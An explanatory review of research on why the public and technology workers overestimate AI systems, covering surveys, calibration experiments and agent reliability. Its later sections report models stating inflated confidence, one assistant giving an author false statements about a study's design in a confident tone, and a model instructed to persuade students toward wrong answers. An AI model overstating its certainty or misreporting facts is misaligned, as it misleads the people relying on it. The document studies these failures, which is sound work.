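# Overestimation of AI capabilities by the public and by technology workers, and what drives it

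## What it means to overestimate an AI system

People overestimate an AI system when they believe it can do more, or succeeds more often, than tests show. Many people make this mistake, including software developers, and it can cause harm. For example, a lawyer who expects too much of a chatbot may file a brief that cites invented cases. Many people also make the opposite mistake and miss out on help a system could have given them. Researchers have studied both errors with surveys, laboratory experiments and workplace trials. Their results are hard to compare, partly because AI changes every few months and partly because writers use "overestimate" to mean several different things.

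### The basic terms

Most of the AI systems discussed here run on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. Developers first set the model's internal numbers, called weights, by training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then adjust the weights using example answers and people's ratings of the model's replies.

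Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes this model from the product that a company builds around it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT combines a model with a chat window, standing instructions, safety filters and often a search tool. An AI agent uses software that passes the model's output to tools such as a browser or a code editor, feeds the results back in as new text, and repeats this over many steps until the task ends. The same model can be used in a product that only answers questions and in one that edits files for an hour. Lin therefore advises anyone who describes what a model can do to name the tools and settings around it.

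Researchers measure these systems mainly with benchmarks and randomised trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it usually tests the AI alone. GAIA, for example, tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Randomised trials measure how AI affects the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a group that uses AI or a group that doesn't. This evens out other differences between the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI.

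### The same task, the same system, the same date

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who decide which jobs to hand to an AI. In the model, p is the AI's true chance of success and p̂ is the chance the worker believes it has. The worker overestimates the AI when p̂ > p and underestimates it when p̂ < p. In the paper's example, the true rate is 65%, an optimistic worker believes it is 70%, and a pessimistic one believes it is 60%. The optimist may rely on the AI too much, while the pessimist does by hand some work that the AI could have done.

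The two errors need not cost the same. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who must choose between spending more effort on each project and taking on more projects. A worker who thinks too highly of the AI cuts the effort per project too far, and over some range a more powerful AI then lowers total output. A worker who thinks too little of it still gains from a better AI, only more slowly. (This is a result about a model. How far real workers behave this way is a separate question.)

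In practice, researchers can only estimate a system's true success rate on a task, p, by running the system and counting successes. A workable definition of overestimation is therefore a belief about what a system can do, or how often it succeeds, that exceeds the system's measured performance on the same task at the same date.

A claim that people overestimate an AI system can be tested only if it specifies the task, the version of the system and the date. The claim "people think ChatGPT is better at law than it is" specifies none of these. Law includes both reciting a famous statute and finding every recent ruling on a narrow point, so without a specific task there is nothing to measure. ChatGPT has a free version and several paid ones, which use different models, so two researchers could test different versions and reach opposite conclusions that are both correct. Companies also replace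 the model behind a product while keeping the product's name. If this year's survey answers about "AI" are compared with a test of a model from two years ago, respondents may look credulous even if they are right about the systems they use now.

The measurement can be wrong too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. When the answer key is wrong, a system that solves the task is marked as failing, and a person who correctly expected it to succeed appears to have overestimated it. A failed test also shows only that the system failed in that set-up, since clearer instructions or better tools might have let it succeed. Tests are therefore better evidence of how often a system succeeds under stated conditions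 than of what it could never do.

### Four errors under one name

A capability error is the belief that a system can do something it cannot do at all. Someone who asks a chatbot with no search tool for yesterday's election result makes this error, because the model's weights stopped changing when its training ended.

A person makes a reliability error when they have seen a system do a task and wrongly conclude that it will succeed nearly every time. This is probably the harder error for the person to notice, because all their evidence is real.

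A reliance error is the behaviour of depending on a system more than one's own opinion of it warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which an observer can count. It defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. That definition covers both a person who was sure the advice was right and a person who had doubts but accepted it anyway. Only the doubter has made a reliance error in the sense used here, while the confident person has a false belief about the AI.

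Some people rely on AI even though they doubt it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI answers because of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, and trusted human experts more. They used AI anyway because it was available at any hour and they could make mistakes in private. This isn't obviously a mistake. A student who gets a doubtful answer at midnight and checks it in the morning is acting sensibly. It becomes a mistake when the student puts the answer in an essay without checking it.

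*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) measures a related gap between intention and behaviour. When participants were asked how they would prefer to do a set of tasks, their answers implied using AI on 33% of them. When participants had tasks to do and AI was available, they used it on 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Stated preference isn't the same as belief about accuracy, so this doesn't measure reliance errors directly, but it does mean that heavy use of AI is poor evidence of a high opinion of it. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out.

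A forecasting error means expecting an ability to arrive sooner than it does. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff and American adults, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Nobody can check these forecasts yet. They also don't measure what either group thinks of the systems it uses today, since a person can judge current products accurately and still be badly wrong about 2030.

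### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does the task correctly, across repeated tries and ordinary conditions. A system can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. If a system solves a task on 60% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is about 99%, but its chance of succeeding all five times is about 8%. A salesperson who needs one good demonstration in five tries will almost certainly get it, while an office that needs the task done correctly every day for a working week will very likely see a failure.

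Long tasks widen the gap between how capable an agent looks and how capable it is, because small chances of error add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of completing a 20-step task without a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance is about 36%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as p^N, for N steps that each succeed with probability p, and notes that even at 99% per step the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps. A person who watches the 95% agent for five steps has a 77% chance of seeing no mistakes, and may then trust it to finish the whole task, which it does only about one time in three.

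The rule assumes that steps fail independently, that one wrong step spoils the result, and that nothing repairs an error. An agent that can check its own work breaks the last assumption, and the effect is large:

| Each step right | 20-step success, no repairs | Agent repairs half its errors | Agent repairs four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 98% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |

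With good enough checking, AI systems can complete very long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task without errors in the result. The system split the task into the smallest possible pieces, corrected errors in each piece, and discarded any output whose form suggested a problem. Plenty of work doesn't divide so cleanly, and a mistake can then affect many later steps before anyone notices it.

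Errors are often not independent, either. Wang and colleagues cite a result for the coding agent SWE-agent running GPT-4, an older model. The agent's edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that drop. When errors cluster like this, bad runs contain more errors, but for the same average error rate, more of the other runs contain none. The true success rate for a whole task can therefore be well above or below p^N.

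Whether agents notice their mistakes has to be measured. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

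Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, then reworded the instructions and injected faults such as broken tools. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service benchmark and barely any on GAIA. Agents got better at stating a confidence that matched their success rate, but they remained inconsistent across repeated runs of the same task. The reliability scores deliberately exclude raw ability, so an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it. The study used only two benchmarks, and companies have since released stronger models.

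How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. An employer who removes the reviewer because the agent works nine times in ten is right about its success rate but overestimates how much work it can be trusted to do unsupervised.

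### Jagged competence

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. Yet Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on only 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test. Researchers call this pattern jagged competence, in which a system excels at some hard tasks but fails at some that people find easy. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla.

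AI performance varies by more than subject. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects cases in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, and others in which giving a model more computation to reason with lowered its accuracy. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the failures are local and hard to see from outside, so a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use well. A person who knows a system's average success rate exactly can therefore still overestimate it on the particular task that matters to them.

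### Whose beliefs

Studies of these beliefs compare a few overlapping groups. The general public usually means a sample of a country's adults, many of whom use chatbots to look things up and some of whom don't use them. Technology workers are software developers and others whose job is to build or run computer systems. They often use AI daily but may not know much about how it works. Staff of AI companies build the models, often see new ones before anyone else, and have a financial interest in their success. Executives and investors decide how much money goes into AI, often relying on other people's reports.

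The public and technology workers are often judging different systems. According to a news report, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), OpenAI counts more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, so about one user in eighteen pays. A small group also has early access to models that the public cannot yet use. A developer and a retired teacher who disagree about what "AI" can do may each be describing the system they use correctly.

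### Two hard cases

Overestimation has to be judged separately for each AI system, because a person can be right about one and overestimate another. Someone might read, correctly, that the newest models can reorganise a large program on their own, and then trust the free voice assistant on their phone just as much. In a comment on a post by Karpathy, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most people would expect. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. At the same time, OpenAI's paid coding model, Codex, could work for an hour restructuring an entire code base. A survey that asks only "how capable is AI?" gets one answer from this person, so it cannot separate their accurate belief about Codex from their overestimate of the voice assistant.

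The same confusion can also lead people to underestimate AI. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports Karpathy's complaint that many people based their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Such a person may judge the free version accurately and still underestimate the best paid one.

Suppose someone says in January that an AI agent can prepare a company's accounts unsupervised. Tests that month show it failing most of the time, but a new model passes them in July. The January claim was still an overestimate, because anyone who relied on it then would usually have got bad accounts. If the person had said that an agent would be able to do this by summer, that would have been an accurate forecast. From July, the original belief is accurate because the AI improved, even though the person has learned nothing new.

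The same thing happened more slowly in machine translation. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated as well as professional humans, and other researchers showed that the experiment behind the claim was flawed. Sharoff (2026) observes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that by 2025 the claim looked much more reasonable. The critics were right about the system they examined, but a reader who still relied on their verdict in 2025 would have risked underestimating machine translation.

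## What the public and AI company staff believe AI can do

To show that people overestimate AI, researchers first need to know what those people think it can do. They usually find out through surveys, but many of the best-known polls about AI measure how people feel about it instead.

### Ability, hope and trust

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, collects many such polls. In two 2024 surveys, 84% of AI experts and 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. The other adults don't all think AI is bad at medicine. One may doubt that it can read a scan correctly, while another may think it reads scans very well but fear that insurers will use it to refuse treatment.

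The polls from other countries in the same review have a similar limit. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and 56% believed AI would cut the time it takes them to get things done. In China the figure was 78%. This question comes closer to measuring beliefs about performance, but a person can expect to save time with a system that makes many mistakes. In a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 53% of employees said they trust AI for work. Trust was much higher in India, China and Nigeria than in most of Europe and North America. Without tests of the systems those employees use, it is unclear whether Indian workers, for example, are more credulous or have had better results.

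Reluctance to use AI at work does not necessarily reflect a low opinion of its ability. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, asking how well an AI tool could do each of 14 work tasks today (Anthropic, 2026). For research, 75% of people rated AI as good as humans or better. Yet even for the tasks on which they rated AI highest, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

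### What people think AI can do today

Service and support got the lowest rating in the same survey, with 44% of people thinking AI was as good as humans or better. Anthropic counted people who answered "don't know" in the total, so the other 56% didn't all think AI was worse. The question also didn't specify which AI system or which human to compare, and the correct answer is different for a trained librarian than for a distracted colleague.

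In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their own work AI could do. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% said between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% said between 60% and 90%, and 4% said their entire job. These figures don't establish the headline's claim. They show that 51% of users put the share at 30% or more and 18% put it at 60% or more, so the proportion who said half or more is between 18% and 51%.

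Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares these users' answers with a measure, based on observed use, of how much of each occupation's work already involves AI. The users' estimates were higher. Some of them may be overestimating AI, but observed use doesn't show the limit of what AI can do, since people may not have tried it on tasks it could do, or may do them with another company's product.

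### Anthropic's August 2026 survey

Sacher and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the public with people who build AI, asking 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. They asked when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what is technically possible, whether or not any employer would use AI for the task. Other questions covered how widely people will adopt AI, how independently it will work, how much time it saves and whether workers who lose their jobs will find new ones.

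The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now. They differed sharply about 2030 and about the time AI saves:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work time that AI could do by 2030 (public figure: adults with jobs) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 (public figure: US workers) | 5% | over half |
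| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (public figure: adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public between 11 and 23 August using an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to answer online surveys and so are not a random sample of the population. To correct for this, the researchers weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education, region and income, so that people from underrepresented groups count for more. Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can't correct for differences within those groups. For example, the panel has no 70-year-olds without a computer, who probably differ from 70-year-olds who enjoy online surveys. If people who are comfortable online think better of AI, the true public figures are somewhat lower than the published ones.

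The two questionnaires also treated uncertainty differently. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those people out of the percentages for that question. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The 39% of the public who expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI is therefore a share of those who gave a view. As a share of everyone Morning Consult asked, it would be between 31% and 34%. The gap between the public and staff is so wide that excluding the "don't know" answers barely affects the comparison, but quoting 39% as the share of all Americans who expect such a discovery would overstate that share.

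Opinion may also be changing. Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, and the figure for a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. The other answers changed less.

### Why the staff expect more

Anthropic's staff may know more than the public about what AI can do. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, points to their larger budgets for AI tools and frequent access to unreleased models. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and individual employees produced more as they took up new tools. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of both studies, estimates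 that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. If he is right, its staff have already seen some of the capabilities that the public is guessing about.

The public and the staff also do different work, and a programmer and a roofer should give different answers when asked how much of their own job AI could do by 2030. In the public survey, people in skilled trades, production and transport gave some of the lowest estimates, while those in technology, business and finance gave higher ones, as the staff did. The averages of 28% and 75% could therefore both be correct. The Nobel question, however, has the same correct answer for everyone. If AI can make such a discovery by 2030, most of the public who gave a view will have been wrong, and if it can't, nearly all the staff will have been.

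The staff's expectations might be too high for reasons unrelated to what they have seen. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. The company, which *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a $1 trillion public company, also gains when customers and investors expect rapid progress. Anthropic chose the questions and published the answers. However, Morning Consult collected the public's replies, and the authors state that staff answers are not company forecasts. Some of the results could also be bad publicity for the company. Most of the staff expected US unemployment to pass 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% at the time, according to IT之家.

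Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to work out what they implied for US economic growth in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. Respondents did not necessarily believe these figures, which the model derived from their answers. Even the public's answers imply growth more than twice last year's 2.2%. Beliefs about time saved rest on people's own impressions of their speed, which can be some way off their measured speed.

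### Experts expect faster adoption than the public does

Other surveys also find that the public expects less of AI than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and members of the public to forecast a range of AI milestones. Stanford HAI reports that the two groups agreed only 9% of the time on questions about capability. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases.

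The forecast for working hours shows the gap well. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. A quarter of the experts put the figure above 30%. (The summary at the front of the chapter gives the experts' figure as 80%, but this looks like a misprint. The body of the chapter gives 18%, and it puts the gap between the groups at 8.2 points.)

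This forecast is about how much people will use AI, which may be less than they could. A hospital, for example, might take years to approve a tool that already works. This is probably part of why the 10% forecast is so much lower than the 28% of their own work time that employed adults thought AI could do by 2030, although the surveys also differ in sample and wording.

The public isn't necessarily wrong to expect less than the experts, either. The experts could be too optimistic, and the 2030 figure can't be checked until 2030. On one question, though, the public has turned out closer to the truth than the experts. It gave a higher probability to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, has since been proved with AI.

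### How people think a chatbot finds its answers

A person's estimate of how often a chatbot is right may depend on how they think it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults on this point. A post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's website, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), analyses the data. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer knew what happens when someone asks a question:

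| What the chatbot does when it answers | Share of adults who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a human who writes the answer | 6% |

The second row is the best description of a language model. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it.

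Believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could make people expect too much accuracy. If it did, getting an answer would be evidence that it had found one, since a library catalogue, for example, returns nothing when it has no entry for a book. But a language model without a search tool can produce a plausible answer whether or not its training gave it the information, so a confident reply is much weaker evidence that it has the information.

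Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 70% of the questions someone asks. On the other 30%, it admits ignorance one time in five and otherwise makes up a wrong answer. It will then answer 94 of every 100 questions, and 70 of those answers, or about 74%, will be right. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a database will expect nearly all of them to be right. That person may also check a doubtful answer by asking again, believing that two identical answers confirm each other. But the model may repeat an answer only because it is likely to make the same mistake twice.

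The survey didn't ask people how accurate they think chatbots are, so the link between trusting chatbots and believing they look up answers in a database remains a hypothesis. That belief could also lower expectations, since a machine that only retrieves answers couldn't write a new program or prove a new theorem. The belief is also less wrong than it used to be. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so someone who has watched one do this has some reason to think it looks things up.

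Only 51% of people knew what it means to say that an AI "hallucinates", the usual term for making things up. The question tested vocabulary, though the post treats the result as evidence that half the public doesn't know AI can invent facts. A paralegal who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case understands the danger well, even if she has never heard the term.

### Checking the beliefs against performance in 2026

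The public and Anthropic's staff agree about what AI can do today, but both could be wrong. If the staff had unreleased models in mind and the public had free chatbots, the same answer may not be accurate for both. Comparing the answers with AI's results on each task would show whether they are accurate.

Everyday email is one of the easier of the eight tasks. A proper test would have judges compare emails by an AI and by a skilled professional without knowing who wrote which. The research organisation Epoch AI has looser evidence from *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed US adults about ten kinds of work task. Respondents said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. That fits the idea that AI handles routine writing well, but it doesn't measure quality, because people mostly use AI where they expect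 it to work, and a tired employee may send a mediocre email. Workers also reported saving time on only 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, so an acceptable draft doesn't always make the job quicker.

Whether people misjudged the hardest capability in the survey depends on what "Nobel-level discovery" means. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely a result of that rank. If it counts, respondents who told Morning Consult in August that AI would not make such a discovery by 2030 underestimated it, and were proved wrong within three months. If the term means laboratory science, the evidence is weaker. Anthropic says in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that Claude designed new protein binders from scratch. These small proteins attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do, and a specialist usually needs weeks or months for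 each target. The work is impressive but not Nobel-level, and Anthropic calls it an early step in drug design. The survey question also doesn't specify whether AI must make such a discovery once or regularly. If it must do so regularly, even the Riemann proof settles little.

Of the 14 tasks in the YouGov survey, people rated AI highest at research and lowest at service and support. But Rabanser and colleagues measured larger reliability gains on simulated customer service than on GAIA, a crude stand-in for research. The public may have the two tasks in the wrong order, at least for how consistently AI does them, but this evidence is rough because a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean higher reliability.

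Beliefs about what AI can do in one's own job are the hardest to check. A Claude user who says AI can do 90% of her tasks could be right even though Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because the index counts whole projects. If AI can do nine tasks in ten, and a project needs eight tasks to go right, it will finish only about 43% of projects on its own (0.9^8), assuming that failures are independent. She would still be unwise to hand over a whole project without checking it.

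## Why people trust wrong answers from chatbots

Most people form their opinion of a chatbot by reading its answers. They usually can't check a reply about a tax rule or a drug's side effects on the spot, so they judge it by how it reads. A wrong answer that reads as well as a right one will raise their opinion of the chatbot when it should lower it. Psychologists study this by showing people answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

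### What the participants saw

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 people in the United States through an online panel. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Few participants knew the exam subjects well, so they had to judge those answers mostly by the explanations.

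The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. For exam questions, they took its probabilities for the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For trivia questions, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Participants never saw these numbers, and chatbot users don't normally see them either.

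The researchers chose questions on which the model's probabilities ranged from low to high, so the model was likely to get many of them wrong. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o on 63%. Someone who asks a chatbot easier questions will get a higher share of right answers, so the same level of trust would be less mistaken.

### The calibration gap

To measure calibration, the researchers group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average of these differences, with larger groups given more weight. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

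Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 65 right. It assigns a probability of 90% to 50 of its answers, of which 43 (86%) are right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 22 (44%) are right. These probabilities are off by 4 and 6 points, so the model's calibration error is 5 points. A person who reads the model's explanations assigns a probability of 90% to 80 of the answers, of which 56 (70%) are right, and 60% to the other 20, of which 9 (45%) are right. These probabilities are off by 20 and 15 points, so the person's calibration error, weighted by the number of answers, is 19 points. The calibration gap is the difference between the two errors, 14 points.

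In the experiment, people's error was much larger than the model's for all three models. With GPT-3.5, people's error was about 29 points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject. On the exam questions, most of the error came from overestimating the model.

### The discrimination gap

A person can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. A participant who gave every GPT-3.5 answer a 55% chance of being right would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but would have had no idea which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

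In a hypothetical example, a model gives five answers, three right and two wrong. It assigns probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60% to the right answers, and 65% and 40% to the wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher probability in five of them, so the model scores 5/6, or 0.83. A reader assigns 95%, 80% and 70% to the right answers, and 90% and 75% to the wrong ones. The right answer has the higher probability in only three of the six pairs, so the reader scores 0.5. The discrimination gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.33.

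The real gaps were smaller than this, but people were still only slightly better than chance:

| Model | Questions | Score from the model's own probabilities | Score of people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models' internal numbers contained useful information about which answers were wrong, and most of it didn't reach the reader.

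### Longer explanations and more confident wording

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied their instructions to the models, asking for answers worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34.

Readers rated "I am not sure" answers as much less likely to be correct than "I am sure" answers. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence, although explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

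It isn't clear that the number of words itself mattered, since a longer explanation also contains more reasons. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between the length of a chatbot's answers and how persuasive they were, but the answers also differed in other ways, so the design can't isolate the effect of length. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants preferred the lower-quality of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. I expect length matters mostly as a sign of effort and detail.

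Both gaps narrowed when the chatbot's wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. This simulates a better chatbot from existing data, so it doesn't show that people would respond the same way to a chatbot they used every day. Participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They could see which answers were doubtful but didn't know the right ones, so the warnings would be more useful to people who could look the answers up.

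### Wrong advice about films

Qi and Wang, whose model of overconfident workers appeared earlier, cite an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. In the experiment, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Language models tend to invent such details because online text rarely mentions them.

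The control group answered the same six questions without AI. The other group could click to see an answer from Step 3.5 Flash, a model made by the company StepFun. In the study that measured confidence, with 812 participants, the researchers showed recorded answers that they knew to be wrong. Everyone could reply "I don't know". Half of each group also earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one:

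| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

The popular summary mixes two results. Without money at stake, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and two and a half times as confident. With money at stake, they were right half as often as people without AI, and twice as confident.

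Without AI or money at stake, people attempted 83% of the questions and got about a third of those right. With AI, they attempted nearly all of them but got only a tenth right, so the AI's wrong answers must have replaced some correct ones as well as filling in blanks. Paying people for accuracy helped a little, and they asked for the AI's advice less often.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the experiment can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films also has some reason to believe its next answer. The experiment does show that people didn't recognise wrong answers. In a later study, the advice appeared without being requested, as AI summaries do in search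 engines, and the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether university students trust a chatbot less after it has misled them a few times. Each student answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

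In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The feedback helped, but 61% of students whose adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions still adopted its answer to the fifth, compared with 95% of those whose adviser had always been right. The researchers chose a fifth question that the student was unsure about, which probably made persuasion easier. Students' average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

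Without feedback, students didn't learn which advisers to trust. The adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. Someone who follows bad tax advice may find out a year later, and someone who gets a wrong answer about a historical event may never find out.

GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot, but people also struggle to notice bad advice when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.8 out of 7 after correct AI advice and 5.7 after incorrect advice.

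### Why the model's tone gives little warning

A person who doesn't know the answer will often hesitate or say so, and listeners use this to decide how far to trust them. Chatbots give a much weaker signal. One way to test it is to ask a model to state a probability that its answer is right, then compare that number with its success rate. Researchers call a model overconfident when the number is too high:

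| Test | Model | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of questions | 11 models from 2024 and 2025 | 88% | 79% |
| Questions about financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% |
| Questions about financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
| Open mathematical problems, before attempting them | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average stated confidence was 34%, but their true chance of being right was under 10%. Users are therefore most likely to get a falsely confident answer on hard questions, where a warning would help.

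In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% on all 123 of its answers to financial questions, including the 21 that the scoring program marked wrong. The test has only 41 different questions. The program also rejected some correct answers for their format, so the true gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller. Sánchez also describes how Claude Fable 5, while helping him with the paper, gave him accurate tables of results along with three false statements about the study's design, in the same tone. He found the errors by checking the source documents.

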